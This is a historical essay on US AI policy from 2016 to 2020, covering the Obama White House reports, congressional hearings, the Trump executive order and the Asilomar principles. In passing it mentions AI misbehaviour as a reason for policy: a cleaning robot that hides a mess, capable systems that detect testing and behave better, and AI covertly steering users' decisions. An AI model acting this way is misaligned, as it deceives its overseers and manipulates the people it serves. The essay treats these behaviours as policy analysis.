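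The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that favoured free markets, wanted officials to avoid talk of doomsday and to step in only when the prospect of harm became "realistic enough". It proposed using cost-benefit analysis to decide. But nobody could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened, as they could for a product with an accident record. A danger that gave little warning would never pass this test in time. The Center also argued against regulation by citing OpenAI as proof that private companies were already thinking ahead about such dangers, although OpenAI's founders had wanted regulation.

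At least one respondent did propose a rule for powerful AI itself. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, expected people to talk to AI systems constantly, and feared that the systems would learn to steer the decisions of hundreds of millions of users without their noticing. He wanted the law to require openness about the purpose and methods of every advanced system. Because some developers might hide their work, he also asked for research on how to detect hidden systems from their use of energy, computer chips and network capacity. With such methods, inspectors could have searched for undisclosed systems rather than relying largely on what companies chose to demonstrate, as Altman's inspectors would have.

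## What did the 2016 White House reports conclude, and did their reasoning hold?

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016. Officials welcomed the technology and trusted existing regulators to deal with its risks in products such as cars. They concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little influence on policy, arguing that the government should do almost the same things whether or not those fears were justified.

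### The three reports

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The subcommittee that Ed Felten co-chaired wrote it after a summer of workshops and public comments. It surveys what AI could do, how the government might use it and what could go wrong, and contains 23 recommendations.

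A companion volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), covered federally funded research, which had cost roughly $1.1 billion in 2015, not counting classified work. Jason Matheny of IARPA, who had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop, co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan. The task force chose seven priorities: long-term research, cooperation between people and AI, ethics and law, safety and security, shared data, standards, and the supply of researchers. It left budgets and detailed agendas to the agencies.

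The campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the plan's chapter on safety, where one paragraph deals with AI that might eventually rewrite its own software. The task force wanted research on how to check that such a system still followed its designers' goals, how to confine it during evaluation, and how it could work out what its users want. The task force cited the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Within two years of the Puerto Rico conference, the problems the campaigners had raised were in a federal plan, although the paragraph came with no funding.

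The Trump administration's 2019 plan built on the 2016 plan, according to the *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still included text from 2016.

The last of the three, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. The report, written partly by the president's economic advisers, cited two very different estimates of the share of US jobs AI might threaten over the next decade or two. Researchers at Oxford asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over, and estimated 47 percent. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks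 within each occupation and estimated 9 percent, because most jobs include something that is hard to automate. A school-bus driver, for example, also has to look after the children.

The economists proposed investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping those who lost their jobs, for instance with better unemployment insurance. They also considered the possibility that AI would replace most human labour, in which case society would need some way other than wages to share out what it produces. They called this scenario speculative but included it to encourage discussion.

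### Twenty-three recommendations, none of them binding

The recommendations in the October survey fall into seven groups.

| Subject | Number | What the NSTC wanted, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for the public good | 4 | Release government data that people can use to train AI |
| Expertise in government | 2 | Give technical experts a senior role in regulation |
| Transport | 3 | Keep developing rules for self-driving cars and drones |
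| Monitoring progress | 3 | Watch for milestones at home and abroad |
| Research, workforce and jobs | 3 | Put basic and long-term research first |
| Fairness, ethics and safety practice | 4 | Check AI that helps to make decisions about individuals |
| Foreign policy, cybersecurity and weapons | 4 | Complete a single policy on autonomous weapons |

None of the 23 recommendations was binding. The NSTC worded each one with "should" or "encouraged", and it did not ask Congress for a law. It addressed 19 to federal bodies and the other four to outsiders, such as companies and universities.

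Three of the reports' recommendations could have led to binding rules later. The Department of Transportation could regulate cars and drones, agencies could attach conditions to their grants to states, and the government could restrict its own use of autonomous weapons. All three relied on existing government powers, and none concerned the development of powerful AI.

The recommendation closest to the campaigners' concerns was that industry should keep the government informed about its progress, including whether it was likely to reach a milestone soon. This was a voluntary version of Altman's idea that companies should regularly show regulators what their systems could do. The NSTC warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, and progress therefore harder to follow, but it proposed nothing to deal with that.

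The NSTC was also stricter about safety in principle than in its recommendations. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers could not be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. Enforcing that rule would amount to licensing, because a regulator would have to decide whether the developers' confidence was justified. The NSTC left that decision to the developers, and recommended only that AI researchers and safety engineers work together to make AI safety a mature branch of engineering.

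### Starting from existing rules

For products that contain AI, the NSTC recommended that regulators think in this order:

1. Consider which risks AI removes as well as which it adds. A self-driving car does not get drunk or tired, but it may mishandle a situation that its designers never thought of.
2. If an existing set of rules already covers the risk, ask whether those rules are good enough or need changing.
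3. If a change would raise costs or delay a useful product, look for a way to reduce the burden without making the product less safe or the market less fair.

This is sensible advice for cars. About one person died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so regulators could compare self-driving cars against that rate. A rule that kept safer cars off the road would lead to more deaths.

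The NSTC's other main example, drone regulation, was more cautious than the general advice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first allowed widespread commercial drone flights in August 2016, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. It planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. This approach is close to what Altman wanted for very capable AI.

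The FAA could do this because Congress had given it authority over the airspace. No agency had such authority over general-purpose AI, and there were no existing rules to start from. The NSTC did not explain what officials should do in that case.

The report justified its approach partly by the public comments. It said the general consensus was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time, and that commenters thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient. The first claim is fair, since even MIRI and Bostrom's institute had advised against broad regulation, but the second overstates the agreement. AAAI, for example, had asked for new laws.

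### "Almost exactly the same" policies

The NSTC gave superintelligence about a page. It described the idea of an intelligence explosion and acknowledged that people might lose control of their future or even die out. It concluded that these concerns should have "little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, while also funding research on longer-term ones.

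This is generally a good way to argue, because if one choice is best however the facts turn out, nobody has to settle the facts first. The Executive Office of the President argued the same way in December, when it observed that most of its proposals for workers would be important even without AI. That was convincing, because good schools and unemployment insurance are useful whether AI takes many jobs or few.

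Applied to superintelligence, the argument needs four premises. The NSTC stated the first two and implied the others.

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Solving today's problems is good preparation for later ones.
3. Apart from some research, no policy is worth adopting now just because the fears might be justified.
4. If the danger gets closer, officials will notice in time to do something about it.

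#### Decades away

Even if the NSTC was right that general AI was far off, that doesn't settle what to do about it. Altman roughly agreed with the NSTC about the timing, writing that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away", but he disagreed about what to do and called for regulation in the same post.

How long the preparation takes matters more. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out in the research plan that the foundations of deep learning dated from the 1960s and needed more than 30 years of further work before they changed the world. If research on controlling AI is that slow, even a danger 30 years away is a reason to start immediately. The task force did ask for such research, so on this point the government's plan was better than the argument for ignoring the fears.

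#### Do today's problems prepare people for later ones?

There was good evidence that the problems of current AI systems carry over, at least in part, to more capable ones. The NSTC reprinted the list of faults from Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes a cleaning robot that hides a mess. A more capable machine could have the same fault, with worse results.

The NSTC also discussed a program that had been accurate on a high percentage of photographs in testing but had captioned some photographs of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Its developers had neither intended this nor looked for it. Fairness and safety do have technical problems in common, because good average results can hide a rare and terrible failure from the testers of any powerful system.

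But some problems appear only in more capable systems. A program that captions photographs can't detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, and it has no plan that a person could interrupt. Engineers can also learn from accidents in cars and photo software because people survive to study them, which might not be true of accidents with more capable systems. And work on privacy or biased data wouldn't stop two laboratories from racing each other, which many of the campaigners feared most.

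#### Would any policies have differed?

Altman's proposals of 2015 are a useful test because he had published them 19 months before the NSTC's report.

| Altman's proposal | If the fears are justified | If they are not | What the NSTC recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must show regulators what their systems can do | An early warning | Paperwork with some use | Voluntary updates from industry |
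| Advanced systems stay off networks, and a person approves each round of self-improvement | Worth trying, though it may fail | A serious obstacle to useful products | Research on confining AI |
| The first superhuman system must follow strict operating rules | Essential, if anyone can write them | Pointless | Research on giving AI human values |
| The government funds developers who comply, especially for safety | A reason to comply | Research worth having, with needless conditions | Research funding without such conditions |
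| A new agency regulates development | Time to build up expertise | Mostly wasted money | More experts in existing agencies |

Only the research funding is clearly worthwhile whether or not the fears are justified. The other policies would be sensible if the fears were justified and hard to defend otherwise. The claim that the right policies are "almost exactly the same" in both cases was therefore wrong when applied to everything people had proposed.

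The NSTC's argument was much more accurate about the policies experts were recommending to the White House, since even the groups that took the danger most seriously had asked for little beyond research. By asking for so little, these campaigners had helped make the argument plausible.

The two cases also differ in how hard the government should push for more powerful AI. The research plan included work towards general AI, and the NSTC wanted more money for basic research so that the field would advance faster. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, had said in July that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Funding faster progress is good policy if AI is merely useful, but if general AI might be uncontrollable, the government should at least make sure that safety research keeps up before it pays people to build it sooner.

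#### When is it worth preparing for something unlikely?

Even if most policies are the same, the few that differ may matter more than the rest. The campaigners had compared safety research to home insurance, and simple arithmetic shows when such insurance is worth buying.

Whether a government should prepare early depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous AI arrives within the period, *r* the amount by which early preparation lowers the chance of a disaster if it does arrive, *L* the loss from a disaster, and *C* the cost of preparing. On average, early preparation is worth its cost if

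*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives within 20 years and that a disaster would cost $10 trillion.

| Invented policy | Cost | Cut in the chance of disaster | Average benefit | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office that tests advanced AI | $2 billion | 5 percentage points | $25 billion | Yes |
| The same office with poor tests | $2 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $0.5 billion | No |
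| Licences that slow the whole industry | $100 billion | 10 percentage points | $50 billion | No |

The testing office in the first row would be worth its cost even if the chance of dangerous AI were only 0.5 percent, while the licences would break even only if the chance were 10 percent. So a government can think the danger very unlikely and still have good reason to prepare for it.

The second row is the best defence of the NSTC. If nobody in 2016 knew how to test for the danger, an early office might have achieved almost nothing. The cut in risk also has to be compared with what the government could achieve by starting later, which may be nearly as much if the warning signs are clear. On the other hand, the calculation treats extinction as just a very expensive accident.

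The NSTC made no such comparison. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy because superintelligence was unlikely in the near future, and it did not consider which precautions would take little money or effort.

#### Would officials see it coming?

Obama answered this question in an interview with *Wired* two months before the report came out, part of which MIRI reprinted. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security threats than about general AI. He suggested benchmarks as a precaution, for something that might be "three decades, five decades" away or might never come.

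This was more careful than dismissing the subject, and the NSTC made it a recommendation by asking its subcommittee to track milestones. But it depends on a long gap between the warning and the danger. Someone has to notice the warning sign and persuade a president and Congress that it matters, and then the government has to pass a law, hire scarce experts and develop tests. Obama was allowing decades for this. If AI went from an obvious warning sign to a serious danger in five or ten years, a government that had only been watching would have to do it all in a hurry.

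### How people received the October report

Sceptics and campaigners both liked the report. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, recommended it as a balanced account that brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the NSTC "wisely ignores" the Singularity, the idea that AI will exceed human intelligence and supplant people. He repeated the report's claim that the immediate actions should be the same whether or not the Singularity is a real prospect, without testing it. He thought current AI systems were brilliant at one task and useless at others, and he saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

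Bundy complained that the NSTC had avoided the difficult questions or passed them to somebody else. It had recognised that learning systems can't explain their decisions, for example, but had not discussed how to deal with this, even though a doctor can't responsibly accept a diagnosis without reasons. It said little about the personal data that Facebook and Google were collecting, and it left autonomous weapons and jobs to later work. Bundy expected that AI would at first destroy more jobs than it created, possibly causing a period of mass unemployment. He also wanted the government to teach the public the difference between narrow and general AI, because people naturally assume that a machine that can beat a champion at Go must be fairly good at driving.

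MIRI called the report "very promising". It was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. It also noted that the NSTC had cited a paper by a MIRI researcher. It reprinted the passage about "almost exactly the same" policies without objecting.

Bundy and MIRI both praised the NSTC, Bundy for setting superintelligence aside and MIRI for taking the subject up. Both could cite the same passage, in which the NSTC held that the concerns should not be "the main driver" of policy but that prudence required some attention to them. MIRI had good reason to be satisfied, since the White House was now asking for research on such outcomes, whereas seven years earlier the AAAI panel had suggested reassuring the public that they were unlikely. But MIRI had asked for little more than research, so its approval is weak evidence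 that research was enough.

### The forecasts ten years later

In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, thought it "very unlikely" that machines would within 20 years "exhibit broadly-applicable intelligence" equal to or greater than that of humans.

The 2016 prediction runs until October 2036, so it has not yet failed. But AI in December 2026 is much closer to general intelligence than the White House expected. A single model can write and test software, prove new mathematical theorems, and discuss almost any subject in dozens of languages. Whether this already counts as broadly applicable intelligence depends partly on the definition, and progress could still stall before models match people at everything else. Even so, with nearly ten years left, the claim that human-level AI is "very unlikely" by the deadline would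 be very hard to defend.

The NSTC's explanation for its forecast has held up less well than the date it gave. The NSTC described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and noted that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little progress. Developers later trained large networks on a seemingly narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, and in the process the networks learned to translate, summarise, program and answer questions.

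Nobody could have been sure of this in 2016, but there were reasons in the report itself for less confidence:

- In a survey that Nick Bostrom co-wrote, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. People with that view could hardly call it very unlikely by 2036, unless they expected it to arrive almost exactly between those two dates.
- A review of technology forecasts had found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.
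- Recent progress had surprised the experts. On one test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

The NSTC called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, which was reasonable, since the respondents may not have been typical of the field. Some earlier forecasts had also been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. But if long-range forecasts are nearly worthless, they give no more reason to think AI is far away than to think it is near.

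In December, the administration changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed that letter too, along with three other officials. They gave no reason, so they may have changed their minds or just edited the wording.

The economists' predictions were mixed. They expected automation to threaten mainly people with low pay and little education. By their calculation, 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. They thought AI still could not replicate creativity or human judgement. Yet chatbots turned out to be most useful for writing, programming and other office work, much of it done by well-paid graduates. The economists had noticed that AI was getting better at translation, basic writing and composing music, but mentioned this only when discussing the speculative scenario in which work might end.

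#### Three milestones

The NSTC asked researchers how the government would know that general AI was getting closer. Their answers give a fairer test than the 20-year forecast, because each described something observable.

| Suggested milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person | Apparently not reached: robots can do some chores, but none is known to match a person at all of them |
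| One method that handles tasks which used to need several | Reached: similar networks now work with text, pictures, sound and computer code |
| Transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned from one task to many others | Reached: general-purpose models take on new tasks without special training for each |

The NSTC's example of transfer learning was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, all of which ordinary chatbots now do.

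The housecleaning robot was a poor choice of warning sign. In December the Executive Office of the President itself expected such robots to take longer than self-driving cars, because "clean the house" is a much vaguer instruction than driving to an address under fixed traffic rules. That was a good prediction, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. But a government waiting for the robot could miss a machine that does most office work but can't do physical work.

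The other two milestones were well chosen. The NSTC had also named signs that would make the question more urgent, which neither MIRI nor the 2006 nanotechnology committee had done. It asked its subcommittee to keep the list up to date and report to senior officials. But it did not decide what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, such as starting compulsory reporting or setting up an office to test advanced systems. When ChatGPT made the progress obvious to the public in November 2022, the administration that had drawn up the list had been out of office for almost six years.

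## What did Congress and the first Trump administration do with the subject?

Between Donald Trump's election in November 2016 and January 2021, Congress held its first hearings on AI, and the new administration gave federal agencies its own instructions. Legislators heard about the risk of losing control of AI several times, often from OpenAI, but they worried more about falling behind China.

### The Senate asks about Skynet

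On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". In *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, his office called it the first hearing in Congress to deal only with AI. In his opening statement Cruz talked about medicine, traffic and economic growth, and warned against ceding the lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", but he did not mention losing control of AI.

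The witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) by CRA, an association of computing researchers. Cruz asked them whether Musk was right about summoning a demon. Route Fifty (2016) reported that he also asked, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?"

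Horvitz replied that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. He had told the BBC the year before that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI, according to Gizmodo. But he told the senators that it was worth working out early how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Moore called current systems "idiot savants". All four agreed that there was no imminent threat and that people should start thinking about the dangers anyway, CRA reported. They mostly told Cruz how far AI was from the film he had asked about, and did not say what a government should do if AI came closer to it.

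Brockman was the witness most likely to press that question, since Altman and Musk, who chaired OpenAI, had both called for regulation. But in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his written testimony, he asked for none. He wanted:

- more money for basic research, which he thought was far below the level that would be best for society;
- public contests like DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars, in which the best car of 2004 managed seven miles of a 150-mile course;
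- government monitoring of the whole field, with forecasts of when important uses of AI would arrive;
- regular meetings between officials and AI companies, so that the companies would know what to measure in their own work.

Brockman's last two requests endorsed recommendations from the White House's October report. He also wrote that the field was moving from narrow AI systems to general ones, a month after the White House had described a broad chasm between the two. But when the senators asked about timing, he said that general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). A senator could use that range to justify either acting at once or doing nothing for decades.

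He also told the senators that the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research. He described the field accurately for 2016, but the senators did not learn that his co-founder Ilya Sutskever privately expected OpenAI to become less open.

### A bill that defined AGI

On 12 December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, led the effort in the Senate, and John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, introduced the House version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) would have had the Commerce Department set up an advisory committee of 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from research and two from labour organisations. The committee would have had 540 days to report to Congress and no power to make rules.

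The committee could have covered up to half of its spending with private donations, so AI companies could have helped pay for the advice the government received about them.

The bill defined AGI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour, and it sought advice on AGI's development. Its long list of topics ran from jobs, bias and privacy to opportunities in rural areas, but left out safety and loss of control. The committee could still have studied them, since it was free to take up other matters it thought appropriate.

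The House sent the bill to six committees. It had eight cosponsors there, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after being referred to a single committee. The bill had support from both parties and would have imposed nothing on companies, so it probably failed because it was nobody's priority. Most bills in Congress end this way. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, was planning a separate bill for an independent AI commission, according to EPIC's *Algorithmic Transparency Policy* (2017).

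Parts of the bill later became law. Congress reused most of its definition of AI, but not its definition of AGI, in a defence act of August 2018. Cantwell and two colleagues reintroduced the bill in 2020, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development And Understanding* (2020) records. A provision for an advisory committee under the Commerce Department became law at the end of that year.

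### The House hearings of 2018

Will Hurd, a Republican from Texas, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, led a House subcommittee on information technology that held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. At the first, Oren Etzioni repeated his view that rules should fit particular uses of AI. Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI in Obama's White House, spoke at the third for the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018) lists "safety-critical AI" among the Partnership's first subjects, by which the Partnership meant AI in areas such as health care and transport.

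*Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), published in September, discussed jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Despite the title, all its examples concerned narrow AI. It mainly recommended more federal money for research, but also that agencies be able to inspect any algorithm that helped them make important decisions about people. Its discussion of malicious use relied partly on a report that Miles Brundage had written with OpenAI and others, which predicted more effective cyberattacks.

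Hurd and Kelly repeated, almost unchanged, the Obama administration's advice to start from existing rules when regulating AI. They added that a "widely agreed upon standard" for measuring safety and security should come before any new regulation. Regulators need some way to measure what they regulate, but Hurd and Kelly set no deadline for the standard, and companies that didn't want regulation could hold up the standard by not agreeing to it.

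They cited the US government's mostly hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s as a model. Brockman had used the same history in 2016 to argue for caution, because the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and people were still dealing with the consequences.

#### A hearing on general AI

In June 2018 two subcommittees of the House science committee held a hearing on the difference between narrow and general AI. The chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, quoted Musk's warning to the governors about a risk to civilisation. She called the idea of losing control "farfetched", though worth discussing, and said that her constituents cared more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

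The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), records a disagreement about when general AI might arrive. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought it unlikely for decades, "if at all". Brockman replied that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. The usual improvement in computer chips would have produced about a 12-fold increase. He expected the faster growth to continue for another five years, and concluded that nobody could confidently rule out general AI.

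Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, noticed the conflict and asked both men to explain it. Persons said that human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had defined it. That is a reason for doubt, but it didn't address Brockman's figures, because a machine can do a task well without anyone having defined intelligence. Brockman's argument also had a gap, since more computing power would not necessarily lead to general ability. Lipinski was short of time and moved on to the subject of jobs.

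Later estimates put the doubling time closer to six months, so Brockman overestimated the pace. But he was right that more computing power would make neural networks much more capable. He also mentioned a new network trained on 7,000 books, almost certainly OpenAI's first GPT model, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

He described the dangers plainly, including machines that pursue goals their operators specified badly, and he mentioned OpenAI's promise not to join a race to the bottom on safety. His main request was again that the government measure progress.

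### China becomes the main reason to act

Most legislators saw competition as a reason to develop AI faster, whereas the campaigners of 2015 had seen it as a reason to regulate. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. At the June 2018 hearing, the science committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, cited Chinese plans to spend $7 billion on AI and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Randy Weber, a Republican from Texas, asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot, and all three witnesses, including Brockman, said yes.

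The legislators argued fairly that rules binding only American companies would not make a Chinese system safer, and Hurd and Kelly feared that authoritarian governments would care less about the ethics of AI in war. But a race between countries was the danger that most needed an agreement between governments, and telling American developers to hurry did nothing to address it.

In the defence act of August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its 15 members were to recommend how the United States could advance AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, led it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Three of the four witnesses from Cruz's hearing (Horvitz, Moore and Chien) were members, as was Jason Matheny, the former head of IARPA. Several commissioners worked for companies that sold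 computing services to the government, so they had an interest in the spending they recommended.

The commission published its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021. It warned that China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and called for federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

The commissioners took safety seriously where soldiers and spies would depend on AI. They gave a chapter to "justified confidence", meaning good evidence that a system will work as intended, and asked for much more testing. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia or China would keep to it. But they wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They wrote only briefly about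 more general AI. They thought sudden leaps in ability might bring new risks, and advised the government to monitor progress and invest in keeping such systems aligned with human goals. This was a real concession to the campaigners from a commission with this brief, but it created no duty for any developer.

### An order, a memorandum and an act

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) summarises its five principles as technological breakthroughs, technical standards, training, public trust and an international environment that favours American innovation. The order required agencies to make AI a priority in their research budgets and give researchers better access to federal data and computers. It also required the National Institute of Standards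 and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that writes technical standards, to plan the government's part in setting standards for reliable AI. The order provided no new money and bound only the government. It promoted the development of AI and left any regulation to the agencies that oversaw AI's uses.

Trump also ordered the White House budget office to tell those agencies, within 180 days, how to approach regulation. The office issued its memorandum on 17 November 2020, about 15 months late. It set out ten principles, including public participation, fairness, safety and a comparison of costs and benefits. Before regulating an AI product, an agency had to consider whether it needed a new rule or could rely on guidance, trials or voluntary standards. It also had to compare the product with the system it would replace rather than demand perfection.

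The memorandum covered only narrow AI used outside government. It expressly excluded general AI, which its drafters considered theoretical. Agencies had until May 2021 to publish plans, by which time Trump had left office. At the end of 2022, Stanford researchers found that most agencies had not published them.

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. His objections had nothing to do with AI. The act's main requirements were:

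- an office in the White House to coordinate federal work on AI;
- an advisory committee, which began work in April 2022, according to DeFranco and Biersmith;
- a network of research institutes, as part of more than $6 billion that Congress authorised over five years but still had to appropriate;
- a framework from NIST for managing the risks of AI, which companies could use or ignore.

The act was the only one of the three measures that addressed how developers should build safe systems, which it did through research and NIST's framework. But a company could still train a system of any size without telling anyone.

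### One policy under two presidents?

Adam Thierer, who had recommended "permissionless innovation" to the White House in 2016, later argued that Obama and Trump followed much the same policy on AI. As DeFranco and Biersmith summarise his argument, both administrations took a "light touch" and put growth first, while China and the European Union chose firmer legal frameworks. Thierer favours the light-touch policy, and it looks more like common sense if two very different presidents supported it.

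The evidence on regulation mostly supports him. Both administrations started from existing rules, compared new products with what they would replace, and created no AI regulator. Hurd and Kelly wanted the Trump administration to build on Obama's reports and make sure agencies carried them out, even though their subcommittee had a Republican chairman. This approach also lasted in Congress. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) traced the science committee's "measured approach" back to the 2020 act and warned against rushing to regulate.

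But Thierer's description fits products sold at home better than trade. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite images. Officials were willing to require licences for AI when they worried about who might get it. The two administrations also differed in what they wanted to know about the future.

| Obama's policy in 2016 | What had happened by January 2021 |
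|---|---|
| Start from existing rules | Continued, with stronger warnings against new ones |
| Federal research on AI, including safety | Continued, with an updated plan in 2019 |
| A council subcommittee on AI | Continued, under a more senior committee from 2018 |
| Help for workers | Training continued, but better unemployment insurance was no longer part of the plan |
| Regular reports on milestones towards general AI | Apparently dropped |
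| Updates from industry on its progress | Still voluntary, with no regular system |
| General AI as a subject for policy | Left out of the 2020 memorandum |

Keeping the milestones would have taken very little effort. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. Obama's advisers had listed that kind of flexibility among the signs that general AI was getting closer. In November the budget office told regulators that its instructions did not cover general AI.

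## How did safety advocates gain a lasting place in policymaking?

By the end of 2020, neither Musk's warnings nor Altman's blog posts had led to any rules on AI. Meanwhile, less famous people who shared their worries were founding organisations that could advise officials year after year. Musk said he once had an hour with a president, but an aide who helps draft a bill may work on it for months. Over about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Many of the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

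Between 2016 and 2022, safety advocates relied mainly on shared principles, research written for officials, think tanks, and funding for trained people to work inside government.

### Principles, and a resolution in California

In January 2017 a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar in California produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Five are about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about longer-term issues. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces them in full.

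Signatories of the principles agreed that catastrophic and existential risks needed planning "commensurate with their expected impact", and that systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly needed strict safety and control measures. They also agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Three months earlier, the White House had called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The institute's 2015 letter had not required its signatories to take any position on superintelligence or extinction.

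But the principles leave open who should do any of this. A company could read "strict safety and control measures" as a promise to supervise itself, while a legislator could read it as a case for a regulator. Teams are supposed to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but the principles include no method for catching a team that does. This vagueness probably made it easier for people at competing laboratories to sign, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google.

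The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) counts more than 3,800 "AI researchers and experts" besides the famous signatories. The institute's *AI Principles* page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so most of the signatories were apparently not AI researchers.

Kevin Kiley, a Republican in the California Assembly, proposed that the state legislature endorse the principles. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and that the principles' supporters included Musk, Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. Famous supporters still helped, but now by signing a text that a legislator could adopt. Legislators discussed the resolution four times between June and August 2018, for about an hour in total according to the timings in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018),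 and nobody in either house voted against it.

The resolution had no legal force. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains that a resolution states the legislature's opinion, does not have the effect of law and never goes to the governor. Legislators used the same kind of measure in 2019 to recognise Infrastructure Week. The only instruction in the AI resolution was for a clerk to send copies to Kiley. The institute therefore exaggerated when it announced that "the State of California" had endorsed the principles.

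Legislative staff did cite the resolution. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) mentioned it in an analysis of a bill on the most powerful models, which the governor later vetoed. The staff called the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive" and summarised one of their aims as recognising that AI's risks are potentially catastrophic or existential. In June 2025, in an analysis of a bill on AI liability, the committee's staff quoted that summary as if it came from the principles. Under the original wording, people should plan for such risks in proportion to their expected impact, which is a weaker claim. None of this shows that the resolution caused either bill.

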